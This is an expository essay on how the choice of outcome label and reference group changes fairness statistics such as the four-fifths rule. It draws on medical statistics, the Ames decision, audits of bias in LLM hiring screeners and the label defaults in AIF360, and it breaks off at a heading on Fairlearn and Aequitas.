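Medical statisticians have debated the same asymmetry since the 1950s. In 1958 Mindel Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, published "Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If a treatment lowers mortality, a researcher can report the percentage increase in survivors or the percentage decrease in deaths, and the two are often very different. Sheps argued that the choice should depend on whether the treatment helps or harms.

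*Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) explains Sheps's reasoning with her examples. If a polio vaccine never causes polio, the percentage decrease in cases is the share of people it protects among those who would otherwise have caught the disease. The percentage increase in healthy people has no such interpretation. If smoking never saves a life, the percentage decrease in survivors is the share of people it kills among those who would otherwise have lived. Sheps's rule is therefore to count the dead when measuring a benefit and the living when measuring a harm.

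The rule is useful when a doctor wants to apply a trial's result to a patient whose risk is higher or lower than that of the people in the trial. A ratio works for this only if it stays roughly constant across patients. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which borrows Sheps's title, uses causal models to show that her preferred ratio is stable under certain biological conditions. The wrong ratio can give impossible answers. For example, if a firm lays off half of group 1, multiplying that rate by 2.5 would predict that it lays off 125% of group 0.

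Sheps's rule does not settle the layoff case, because applying it requires deciding which group is the baseline. Suppose group 1's rates are the baseline, showing what would happen without bias, and bias against group 0 makes some people lose their jobs but saves nobody's. Bias is then a harm, so under the rule the analyst counts the people who keep their jobs. The firm would have kept 96 people in group 0 but keeps 90, so 6 of those 96, or about 6%, lose their jobs because of bias. Now suppose group 0's rates are the baseline and favouritism protects group 1. Favouritism is a benefit, so the analyst counts layoffs, and favouritism spares 6 of the 10 people in group 1 who would have lost their jobs, or 60%. The layoffs are the same in both cases, but the analyst's choice of baseline changes the result by a factor of almost ten.

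According to Huitfeldt, analysts rarely use one approach that fits Sheps's rule, possibly because they would need to know the direction of the effect before specifying their model. The switch relative risk, which van der Laan and colleagues proposed in 2007, automates the choice of ratio based on whether the risk goes up or down. With group 1 as the baseline, it gives 0.94 whether the analyst has coded 1 as retained or laid off. This improves on the ordinary ratio because the outcome label no longer matters. But with group 0 as the baseline, it gives 0.4, so the choice of reference group matters even more than with the ordinary ratio.

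### Rare outcomes and health disparities

Statistical agencies have sometimes dealt with the asymmetry by adopting a convention, as the US National Center for Health Statistics did in 2005 (Scanlan, 2014, *Race and Mortality Revisited*). The agency's example was mammography among women over 40. Between 1990 and 1998, the share who received mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0% among white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% among Hispanic women. The disparity seemed to shrink when measured by who received a mammogram, because the ratio of the white rate to the Hispanic rate fell from 1.17 to 1.13, but it seemed to grow when measured by who did not, because the ratio of the Hispanic rate to the white rate rose from 1.16 to 1.24.

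The agency recommended measuring all health disparities by the adverse outcome, for consistency. Healthy People 2010, the federal program of national health goals, followed this rule, but a 2013 World Health Organization handbook measured disparities in healthcare by the favourable outcome. A rule like the agency's stops researchers from picking whichever ratio suits them. But it does not show that the adverse outcome is better to count, and it only works if people agree on which outcome is adverse. The official figure for the layoffs would be 2.5 under this rule.

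Reversing the outcome label can reverse the verdict on a policy. One study looked at a rule that required children to be vaccinated against hepatitis B before entering school. Vaccination among fifth graders rose from 8% to 46% for white children and from 3% to 33% for Black children. The study concluded that the requirement had dramatically reduced the disparity, because the ratio of the white vaccination rate to the Black rate fell from 2.67 to 1.39. But the ratio of the Black unvaccinated rate to the white rate rose from 1.05 to 1.24.

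Scanlan, a lawyer who has written about this pattern since 1987, argues that it is systematic. As an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, and the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. Suppose scores on a test are normally distributed within each group, and 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. If the examiners lower the pass mark until, with the same scores, only 5% of the advantaged group fails, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will fail. The ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09.

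Scanlan thinks this has misled regulators. Federal agencies encouraged schools to suspend fewer students and encouraged lenders to make fewer adverse decisions. They hoped this would reduce racial disparities in those outcomes. But if the agencies measured success by the ratio of suspension rates, a general reduction in suspensions would tend to look like a failure.

The pattern has exceptions. *Risk ratios and Scanlan’s HRX* (2017) proves that it holds if the disadvantaged group's distribution of scores, divided by the advantaged group's, never rises as the score increases. Two normal distributions with the same spread and different averages meet this condition, but if the standard deviations are 1 and 1.1, the pattern can fail in part of the range. In the US poverty data that Scanlan often uses, the pattern still held between 50% and 600% of the poverty line, although normal curves fit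 those data poorly. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) doesn't assume a particular distribution shape. It shows that when the risks are random, the relative risks for an outcome and for its opposite give conflicting results, with probability 1/6, about how an effect differs between two populations.

### Differences, odds ratios and significance tests

The simplest reply is to stop using ratios of rates. A difference in percentage points is the same size whichever outcome an analyst counts, and an odds ratio becomes its reciprocal. The odds of keeping a job are 90/10, or 9, in group 0 and 96/4, or 24, in group 1, so the odds ratio is 9/24, or 0.375. For layoffs it is 24/9, or about 2.67, which is the reciprocal of 0.375. In general the odds ratio is (P₀/N₀) / (P₁/N₁), and swapping *P* and *N* inverts it. The reciprocal that Watkins and colleagues attributed to the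 disparate impact metric would have been correct for the odds ratio.

Cummings, in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*, calls this symmetry convenient but notes that an odds ratio is further from 1 than the ratio of rates when an outcome is common. In the layoffs example, the odds ratio for the rare outcome, being laid off, is 2.67, close to the ratio of rates, 2.5. For the common outcome, keeping a job, the odds ratio is 0.375 and the ratio of rates is 0.94. A manager who read 0.375 as a ratio of chances would wrongly think that members of group 0 were less than half as likely to keep their jobs.

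Scanlan objects that differences and odds ratios also change with how common an outcome is. He illustrates this with four hypothetical employers who hire from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

| Employer | Hiring rates | Ratio of hiring rates | Ratio of rejection rates | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% and 9.0% | 2.22 | 1.14 | 11.0 | 2.53 |
| B | 40.0% and 22.6% | 1.77 | 1.29 | 17.4 | 2.28 |
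| C | 70.0% and 51.0% | 1.37 | 1.63 | 19.0 | 2.24 |
| D | 80.0% and 63.4% | 1.26 | 1.83 | 16.6 | 2.31 |

The ratio of hiring rates makes A look the most biased and D the least, and the ratio of rejection rates reverses that order. The difference between rates ranks C as most biased and A as least, while the odds ratio ranks A as most biased and C as least. Yet Scanlan generated all four rows from the same pair of normal distributions, whose averages are half a standard deviation apart, and varied only the cut-off. He argues that it would be absurd to call one employer more biased in selecting people and another more biased in rejecting them, since these are the same decisions.

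Scanlan instead estimates the distance between the underlying averages from the two rates. For the layoffs, this distance is about 0.47 standard deviations, whichever outcome an analyst counts. The estimate assumes normal distributions, as Scanlan acknowledges, so its accuracy depends on how well that assumption holds.

Scanlan's argument is convincing about how strongly some bias or disadvantage separates the groups, but less convincing about how many people are affected. Employer C turns away 19 more people per hundred from the disadvantaged group than from the advantaged one, while employer A turns away 11 more. That difference matters to the people concerned, even if the same underlying gap produced both results. Some researchers on health disparities have therefore argued that choosing between relative and absolute measures involves a value judgment. Scanlan rejects this, but his own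 example supports it when the question is how many people are affected.

Watkins and colleagues credit the law professor Elaine Shoben with noticing, in two early articles, that selection rates and non-selection rates can seem to give contradictory evidence. Shoben set out a framework for analyzing these cases in *Probing the Discriminatory Effects of Employee Selection Procedures with Disparate Impact Analysis* (1977). She recommended a test of the difference between independent proportions in *Differential Pass-Fail Rates in Employment Testing* (1978), where she also criticized the method in the federal guidelines of the time.

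Such a test asks how easily chance alone could produce a gap this large. In the layoff example, the firm lays off 14 of 200 people overall, or 7%. If both groups faced that same rate, the standard error of the difference would be

√[0.07 × 0.93 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 0.036, or 3.6 points.

The 6-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. The calculation for retention gives the same result because 0.07 and 0.93 only change places. With the same rates and 1,000 people in each group, the gap would be about 5.3 standard errors, far more than chance could easily explain. Unlike the ratio, which measures the size of the gap, the test assesses whether chance could plausibly have produced it.

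Whether the test suits a single round of layoffs is also debatable. Richard Cohn objected in the *Indiana Law Journal* that the people who take an employer's exam are the whole population of interest, so there is nothing to infer from them. Shoben (1980), in *In Defense of Disparate Impact Analysis Under Title VII*, replied that courts also want to know about future applicants, and compared the exam-takers to volunteers in a drug trial, who stand in for patients not yet ill. But she conceded that the people who took a discontinued, one-time promotion exam are the population. By that reasoning, a layoff that will never be repeated leaves little to infer about future employees. An analyst could still ask whether a process that ignored group membership would produce such a gap, but that question is about how the firm made its decisions.

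### When only some people want the outcome

Differences, odds ratios and significance tests solve the problem of a label that is backwards for everyone, but they don't help when the same outcome is good for some people and bad for others. Suppose the firm offers severance pay, and 8 of the 10 people it lays off in group 0 had asked to leave. The other 2, and all 4 people it lays off in group 1, wanted to stay. If a wanted departure counts as +1, an unwanted one as −1 and staying as 0, group 0's total is +6 and group 1's is −4, so group 0 did better from the layoffs. But the layoff rates are still 10% and 4%, so group 0 still appears to have lost more by every measure above.

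Reversing the label does not fix this, since 6 of the 14 departures were unwanted. Suppose instead that all 10 people in group 0 wanted to stay and all 4 in group 1 wanted to leave. The totals become −10 and +4, while the four counts *P*₀, *N*₀, *P*₁ and *N*₁ stay the same. Since either group could have done worse with the same counts, no formula that uses only those counts can identify which one did.

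Equalized odds also takes into account whether each person would have met their targets. That would help only if performance revealed who wanted to leave, and it may not, since a strong performer with another job lined up may be glad of the severance pay while a weak one may be desperate to stay. The scoring above is also too simple, because it counts staying as neutral when some employees may have asked for severance and been refused. To compare the groups properly, an analyst would need to know what each decision was worth to the person who received it, which welfare functions are meant to supply.

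## How the reference group decides who counts as disadvantaged

Even when everyone in the data wants the outcome, an analyst who compares selection rates as a ratio has to choose which group's rate to divide by. That choice can determine whether any group counts as disadvantaged under the test.

### Three choices of denominator

Suppose 600 people from a majority group and 200 each from groups K and L apply for jobs at a company. The company hires 180 people from the majority, 50 from K and 84 from L, so the selection rates are 30%, 25% and 42%. An analyst could divide each group's rate by the majority's rate, by the rate of a group chosen as privileged before seeing the data, or by the highest rate, as the federal four-fifths rule does.

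| Reference group | Majority (30%) | K (25%) | L (42%) | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority | 1 | 0.83 | 1.40 | None |
| K, named in advance as privileged | 1.20 | 1 | 1.68 | None |
| L, which has the highest rate | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1 | The majority and K |

When the majority is the reference group, the test flags no group. The company hires people from K at only 60% of the rate for L, but the test never compares those two groups. When the group with the highest hiring rate is the reference, the test flags both K and the majority.

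Naming the reference group in advance can produce any row of the table, depending on which group is chosen. Choosing K looks perverse once the rates are known, but it might have seemed reasonable beforehand, since K could be the wealthiest group in the region and still do badly at this company.

L shows why Watkins and Chen object to using the majority as the reference group, since a minority has the best rate here. They prefer a generalization that keeps the highest rate as the reference, so the results determine which groups count as disadvantaged and nobody has to label them first. Someone must still label the outcome as good or bad.

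A practical weakness of the highest-rate rule is that a small group can have the highest rate by chance. If a fourth group had five applicants and the company hired three of them, its 60% rate would become the denominator. Every other group would then fall below 0.8, including L at 0.70. The federal guideline allows for small numbers, but the formula alone does not. The majority's rate is usually steadier because it is based on more people.

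### Symmetrized ratios and their cost

For two groups, Watkins and Chen's symmetrized test uses the smaller of the ratio and its reciprocal. The ratio between L and the majority is 1.40 or 0.71, depending on which group is in the denominator. The test uses 0.71 in both cases and flags the pair because 0.71 is below the lower limit of 0.8. Their paper misprints the upper limit as 5, which would let L's 1.40 pass, but its discussion of software gives the correct range, 0.8 to 1.25.

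For more than two groups, they suggest dividing every group's rate by the highest and reporting the worst result:

R = (lowest selection rate) / (highest selection rate) = 25 / 42 = 0.60.

This equals the smallest of the pairwise symmetrized ratios, which here are 0.83, 0.71 and 0.60. The single number doesn't show that the majority failed too, so an analyst has to look at the separate ratios to see who is affected.

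Testing in both directions also produces more false alarms. Suppose two groups have 50 applicants each and everyone has a 30% chance of being hired. A one-sided ratio will fall to 0.8 or below by chance about a quarter of the time. The symmetrized ratio will do so about half the time, because either group can end up with the lower hiring rate. With 1,000 applicants in each group, both tests would almost never give a false alarm.

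Watkins and Chen also warned in 2024 that the legal significance of a symmetrized ratio was unclear because it raises the question of "reverse discrimination", or discrimination against a majority group. The Supreme Court ruled on a related question in 2025.

### The *Ames* decision

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had worked for Ohio's Department of Youth Services since 2004. In 2019 she applied for a promotion and did not get it. The department then demoted her, gave her old job to a gay man and later gave a gay woman the job Ames had applied for. Ames sued under Title VII, claiming the department had discriminated against her because of her sexual orientation.

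An employee without direct proof of discrimination usually begins by showing that she was qualified and that her employer treated someone outside her group better. The employer then has to offer a legitimate reason. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, also required plaintiffs from a majority group to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the defendant was "that unusual employer who discriminates against the majority". Ames could have met this requirement with statistics or with evidence that gay managers had made the decision. But a straight man and a straight woman had made it, with input from a gay supervisor, and she lost. The rule gave groups a polarity, much as a fixed denominator does, because it designated one group as the likely victim before anyone examined the facts.

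On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Title VII draws no distinction between majority and minority plaintiffs. Her opinion quoted *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact liability, for the principle that the law forbids preference for "any group, minority or majority". The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), suggests that citing *Griggs* may help disparate impact law survive a constitutional challenge by presenting it as protecting all groups alike. The Justice Department still concluded a year later that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional.

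The *Ames* decision does not specify which denominator an analyst should use. It concerned only the opening stage of a lawsuit over different treatment of an individual. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) notes that courts may still consider evidence of background circumstances, and that the ruling does not make majority plaintiffs more likely to win at trial. Still, a compliance test that can never detect harm to the majority fits poorly with a statute that protects the majority on the same terms as everyone else.

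### Equal protection or historical disadvantage

Legal scholars describe the underlying dispute as one between anticlassification and antisubordination. Supporters of anticlassification object to treating people differently because of their group, so they think a test should protect every group equally. For supporters of antisubordination, the wrong is keeping down groups that society has long oppressed, so a test should look for harm to those groups in particular.

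The *Harvard Law Review* comment favors antisubordination. It argues that Congress passed Title VII largely to open jobs to Black workers. It also argues that some groups still face more discrimination than others, citing a 2024 survey in which nearly one in four LGBTQI+ adults reported workplace discrimination, and that the rules of evidence should reflect this inequality.

For example, suppose 20% of employers are biased against gay applicants and 2% are biased against straight applicants, and that a plaintiff's evidence is three times as likely if the employer is biased. The same evidence raises the probability of bias to about 43% for a gay plaintiff but only about 6% for a straight one. A court that treats the two cases alike will believe too many straight plaintiffs or too few gay ones.

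Judge Raymond Kethledge followed the Sixth Circuit's background circumstances rule because precedent required it, but he objected that the rule treats some individuals worse than others on grounds that Title VII forbids. His objection is strong when an individual has to bear the extra burden. Under Title VII, an employer could not turn someone down because of their racial group's average test score, and the rule used group averages against plaintiffs in a similar way.

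The statistical argument is weaker in an audit of selection rates than in a courtroom, because an auditor with thousands of decisions can measure which group did worse and has little need to guess from history. That leaves a moral argument that the same gap does more damage to people who face it everywhere they apply.

A symmetric test misses that damage. Suppose members of L struggle to find work at most other companies but do well at this one. The test flags the company anyway, and the company could pass by hiring 62 people from L instead of 84. L's hiring rate would fall to 31%, and the ratios for K and the majority would rise to 0.81 and 0.97. The company would hire 22 fewer people from L and no more from K or the majority.

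A test that checks only a list of historically disadvantaged groups avoids flagging the company on the majority's behalf, but it misses harm to any group not on the list. Somebody must also decide which groups to list. In his concurrence in *Ames*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that courts had no legal authority to guide them in deciding who belongs to a majority. Which group is the majority can also depend on the population being counted. Women outnumber men in the United States, but they are a minority of applicants for many jobs.

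Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, trace the disagreement to Aristotle's principle that equals deserve equal treatment. People differ in many ways, so a society has to decide which differences matter for a given decision. It may decide that a protected attribute must never weaken a person's claim, or that the attribute should strengthen it. Bothmann and his co-authors regard both as normative choices. That seems right, so putting either choice into a formula does not justify it.

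An analyst can keep the two questions apart by first reporting the ratio for every pair of groups, then considering history when deciding what to do about the gaps. This works when a human reviews the results, but not when a developer sets software to reject any model that fails a single test, because choosing the test then answers both questions at once.

### Whether fairness methods assume a direction of harm

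An assumption about harm could also enter somewhere other than a group label. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, argue that common fairness methods carry hidden assumptions about how bias works. They compare the biased world that produces the data with an imagined, unobservable fair world without prejudice. Let *f* be a person's chance of the outcome in the fair world and *u* their chance in the biased world. Bias is whatever turns *f* into *u*.

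They list five assumptions that researchers often make without stating them. The one they call "Affirmative Action" holds that separate cut-offs for each group are enough to reach a fair decision. "No Harm, No Foul" holds that fairness problems arise only between groups, so that within one group a decision that fits the data better is also better in the fair world. Favier and Calders prove that all five imply that bias, or the process that would undo it, preserves the ranking of people within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, Affirmative Action requires that for any two members *x* and *y* of the same group,

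if f(x) ≤ f(y), then u(x) ≤ u(y).

Bias can then shift a group up or down relative to others, but it cannot move one member past another.

One worked example concerns the chance of earning a PhD among people who speak one, two or three languages. In the fair world, the chances are 1%, 2% and 4% for non-religious people and 1%, 3% and 3% for religious people, so both groups average 2.3%. In the data, academic bias against religion lowers the chances for religious people to 0%, 1% and 2%. Selecting everyone with an observed chance of at least 2% would wrongly reject religious people who speak two languages, whose chance in the fair world is 3%. Lowering the cut-off for religious people to 1% corrects the mistake.

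The condition above is strict enough to fail in this example, even though separate cut-offs happened to work for this decision. Religious people who speak two languages have the same chance in the fair world as those who speak three, but the data rank those who speak three higher. The reverse condition holds, because nobody whom the data rank higher has a lower chance in the fair world.

The paper's title refers to cases in which bias reorders people. Suppose a screening model favors men, and two men apply. One writes his CV in the third person, using "he" throughout, and the other writes "I". The model may score the first man higher because his CV makes it clearer that he is a man. If the second man is slightly better qualified, the bias has ranked them in the wrong order. A separate cut-off for men can't fix this, because any cut-off that admits the second man also admits the first.

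The assumptions limit how bias can reorder people within a group, but they don't determine which group gains or loses overall. Favier and Calders say that their symbols for the two groups are arbitrary, and their proofs hold whichever group gains. Bias that preserves the ranking within a group can also raise some members' chances and lower others'. For example, suppose bias changes a person's fair chance f to u = 0.2 + 0.5f. Someone with a fair chance of 20% rises to 30%, and someone with a fair chance of 60% falls to 50%, but the first person still ranks below the second.

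Favier and Calders cite experiments by Goethals and colleagues as evidence that the assumptions matter in practice. The experiments compared rankings from ordinary models with rankings from models adjusted for fairness, and many of the adjusted models reordered people within the same group. Favier and Calders conclude that the assumptions must then be false. But an imperfect training method may have caused the reordering, and the reordering does not show that the original bias reordered anyone. Experiments that change only an applicant's name can test more directly whether bias reorders people, at least when the biased decision-maker is a model.

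### Audits of language models as recruiters

Such experiments have become common since employers began using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to screen applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one of the largest in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. For about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, they wrote pairs of fictitious applicants matched in education, work history, age and gender. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They asked each of 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone screen, yes or no, across 24,024 pairs. For 13 of the models, they also compared men with women, in 48,048 pairs.

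| Model and release date | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

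Only the oldest model favored White applicants and men. Its racial preference was in the direction that US field experiments with human recruiters would suggest. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names and four showed no clear difference. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender comparison favored women.

Most of these gaps are too small to fail the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which called back about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79. An auditor who had named men as the privileged group would divide the women's rate by the men's, get 1.26 and pass the model.

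The split decisions are also relevant to Favier and Calders's condition. Gao and colleagues set the models to answer deterministically, so if bias had only moved one racial group up or down without reordering it, every pair with one yes and one no would have favored the same race. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 such pairs favored the White name and 443 favored the Black name. Either the names carried other signals, such as age or class, or the effect of race differed between kinds of applicants.

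An earlier audit supports the second possibility. An and colleagues, who summarize their work in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100, with qualifications assigned at random. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these average scores relative to White men:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 |
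| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |

A Black name lowered men's scores and raised women's. Black women scored highest of all, although adding the penalty for Black men to the bonus for White women would put them slightly below White men. An auditor who compared only races, with equal numbers of men and women, would find Black applicants about 0.07 points behind and might mistake Black women for a disadvantaged group. The differences are small, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, Black women's chances of advancing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than White men's, and Black men's would be 1.4 percentage points lower.

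The two audits disagree about gender in GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues found that it favored men, while An and colleagues found that it favored women by about 0.45 points. The model had to answer yes or no in one audit and give a score in the other, and the audits may also have used different versions of it. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that bias reversed between generations of models already rested on a single model from 2023, and this disagreement weakens it further.

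Audits of Claude 3.5 Sonnet conflict in the same way. It was among the five models that gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' study, but when *FAIRE* (2025) had it rank candidates, it favored men, with an average rank of 1.11 against 1.89 for women. GPT-4o favored women in the same test. Rankings can also depend heavily on the order in which candidates appear. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time, but when a man and a woman competed, it chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. In an audit that doesn't balance the order, this position bias could look like gender bias.

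Most of the recent audits of chat models found a preference for women. Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* tested 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all the models consistently preferred women, according to a review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The gaps consistently favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Simple instructions to avoid bias, which had seemed to work in tests with less detail, failed under these conditions.

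The cause is uncertain. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, who also found slight preferences for women and non-White candidates, hypothesize that developers' efforts to remove bias after a model's initial training may be responsible, and that would fit the pattern.

Older screening technology had the opposite racial bias. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* tested embedding models, which convert text into numbers and match résumés to job descriptions by similarity. The models favored White names in 85.1% of tests and female names in 11.1%, and never favored Black men's names over White men's, according to the University of Washington (2024). An employer that replaced an embedding model with a chat model could therefore reverse the racial bias in its screening. If its compliance software kept the same privileged group, it might fail to detect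 the new bias.

This uncertainty also matters in court. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The audits above tested general-purpose models, not Workday's product, so they do not show whether the claims are right. They also compared applicants with equal qualifications. A model that ignored names could still select groups at different rates if the real applicants differed in education or experience.

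*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a vendor's comparison of its own hiring model with general-purpose ones, contains a real counterpart to the three-group example. The study compares scoring rates, the share of each group that scores well. For one of the language models, the rates were 66.6% for Asian men, 59.1% for White men and 49.5% for Black women. Black women's ratio passes the four-fifths threshold if White men are the reference (0.84) but fails if Asian men are (0.74). Dividing people by one attribute at a time also hid some gaps. DeepSeek R1 narrowly passed by race, at 0.809, but it was one of two models with the steepest drops when the study combined race and sex, where the lowest ratio was 0.620.

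The reference can be a résumé without a name instead of a group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to identical ones without. The model it calls Gemini-fast rated an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none. Claude-fast rated a well-qualified human resources candidate higher with a name from any of the three groups than without one. If a model lowers every named group's rating by the same amount, the ratio between any two groups is 1, so comparing groups won't reveal the penalty, whichever group is the reference.

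## Where software, datasets and test suites set the favourable outcome

Analysts who compare selection rates rarely write the formulas themselves. They load their data into a toolkit, try a method on public benchmark data, or test a language model with a published set of questions. In each case someone has to choose which outcome counts as good, and often they did so years ago by setting a default.

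### Favorable labels in AI Fairness 360

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which describes IBM's open-source toolkit of the same name (AIF360), defines a favorable label as one whose value gives the recipient an advantage, such as receiving a loan, being hired or not being arrested. It defines a privileged group as one that has historically had a systematic advantage.

When loading data into AIF360, the user lists which label values count as favourable and which groups count as privileged. According to its documentation, all other values become unfavourable or unprivileged. An outcome therefore can't be neutral, or good for some people and bad for others.

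AIF360 counts a favourable label as a "positive", whatever number the data use for it. In the COMPAS data 1 means a new arrest, so the favourable value is 0. A true positive is therefore a defendant whom COMPAS rated low risk and who was not arrested again. A false positive is a defendant who was rated low risk but was arrested again, which ProPublica called a false negative. However, the AIF360 documentation writes the predicted label as 1 in its formula for disparate impact. A reader who applied that formula literally to COMPAS would compare the groups' rates of high-risk ratings instead of low-risk ratings.

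With *u* for the unprivileged group and *p* for the privileged one, four of the main functions are:

- Disparate impact: P(favourable | u) / P(favourable | p)
- Statistical parity difference: P(favourable | u) − P(favourable | p)
- Equal opportunity difference: TPRᵤ − TPRₚ
- Average odds difference: ½[(FPRᵤ − FPRₚ) + (TPRᵤ − TPRₚ)]

Applying these formulas to ProPublica's counts shows how the results change when an analyst sets a label backwards. In the correct settings, a low score and no new arrest are the favourable outcomes, and white defendants are the privileged group.

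| Settings | Disparate impact | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.63 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Outcome backwards | 1.69 | +0.24 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| Groups backwards | 1.58 | +0.24 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Both backwards | 0.59 | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.21 |

Either mistake alone makes Black defendants look better off. An analyst who makes both identifies the right group for the wrong reason, and most of the numbers barely change. The documented errors concern missing groups and data of the wrong type, so an analyst probably won't get a warning about a label that makes no sense.

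A tutorial for AIF360 partly guards against this by using the same symmetrized ratio that Watkins and colleagues propose. It does so because a correction can overshoot and become unfair to the group that was ahead. All four rows above fail the test based on this ratio, with values of 0.59 or 0.63, but the ratio wouldn't show which group the gap hurts.

Wrong labels matter more for some of the toolkit's repair methods than for others. Reweighing weights each combination of group and outcome so that the two become statistically independent. In the tutorial, it moves the ratio from 0.48 to 1. Swapping the favourable and unfavourable labels would not change the weights. Reject option classification gives the favourable outcome to unprivileged people and the unfavourable outcome to privileged people when the model is unsure. If an analyst applied it to COMPAS with the labels swapped, it would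 give Black defendants with borderline scores the high-risk label.

### Defaults in the benchmark data

Many researchers never set these labels because the toolkit supplies them with the data, so the toolkit's choices spread widely. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 118 used the Adult income data, 81 used COMPAS, 35 used German credit and 19 used bank marketing. *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (Hirzel and Feffer, 2023) provides a separate set of labels for 20 data sets, following earlier work where possible.

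| Data set | What 1 means in AIF360 | Favourable in AIF360 | Privileged in AIF360 | Favourable in Hirzel and Feffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffended within two years | 0 | Female; Caucasian | 0 |
| Adult income | Income above $50,000 | 1 | White; male | Above $50,000 |
| German credit | Good credit (2 is bad) | 1 | Male; over 25 | Good |
| Bank marketing | Said yes to a term deposit | Yes | Aged 25 to 59 | 1 |
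| Medical expenditure | 10 or more uses of medical care | 1 | White | 1 |

The two sources broadly agree on outcomes, although Hirzel and Feffer don't explain in their table which answer 1 stands for in the bank data. In four of their 20 data sets, including COMPAS, the favourable value is 0, so a script that always treats 1 as favourable would get those four wrong. Hirzel and Feffer call such choices "subject to interpretation" and recommend consulting the people affected.

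Other software uses the opposite orientation. In the R package fairness, the *germancredit* data include each customer's predicted probability of default, so a higher number means a worse credit risk. An analyst who moved those predictions into AIF360, where good credit is the favourable value, would have to reverse them first.

Group labels are less stable than outcome labels:

- In German credit, the main loader in AIF360 treats people aged 25 or under as unprivileged, while a second loader in AIF360 applies that label only to people under 25. A 25-year-old applicant changes sides between the two.
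- In the bank data, an earlier version of AIF360 treated everyone aged 25 or over as privileged. The current default in AIF360 moves people aged 60 and over to the unprivileged group, following a survey of fairness data sets.
- In COMPAS, AIF360 makes women the privileged group by default, but the usage example on the same page makes men privileged. A note in the second loader of AIF360 warns that its numeric codes for sex are the opposite of those in other data sets.

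Fabris and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex from the German credit dataset, although many papers use sex as the protected attribute. Correcting the polarity would not make the group labels reliable.

The COMPAS default also shows that "privileged" is ambiguous. Bellamy and colleagues define it by historical advantage. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, instead call a group disadvantaged if its rate of positive decisions or its true positive rate is below average. They acknowledge that this assumes higher rates are valuable. The assumption fits their main example, cancer screening, but not high COMPAS scores.

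Bank marketing and medical expenditure are the hardest of the five outcomes to justify as favourable. A term deposit is a savings product the bank was trying to sell. The sale clearly benefits the bank, but whether it benefits the customer depends on the interest rate and how soon the customer needs the money. Buying the deposit is also the customer's own choice, unlike getting a loan or a job offer.

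In the medical data, the "favourable" outcome is heavy use of care. Use is the total of office, outpatient, emergency and home health visits plus nights in hospital, so a person who spent ten nights in hospital had the favourable outcome. The AIF360 tutorial explains this label with a hypothetical scenario in which a model predicts who will need a lot of care and an app uses the predictions to pick candidates for care management, with nurses reviewing the app's recommendations. Being flagged is plausibly good in that scenario, even though the predicted event is often bad.

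That reasoning justifies the label for the model's predictions but not for the past data. In the training data, non-White people reach ten uses at 0.48 times the White rate, and the toolkit reports this as disparate impact, although no app had yet offered anyone help. The gap could mean that non-White people had worse access to care, that they were healthier, or both. A ratio of 0.48 in the app's selections would be easier to interpret.

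### Thresholds in Fairlearn and Aequitas

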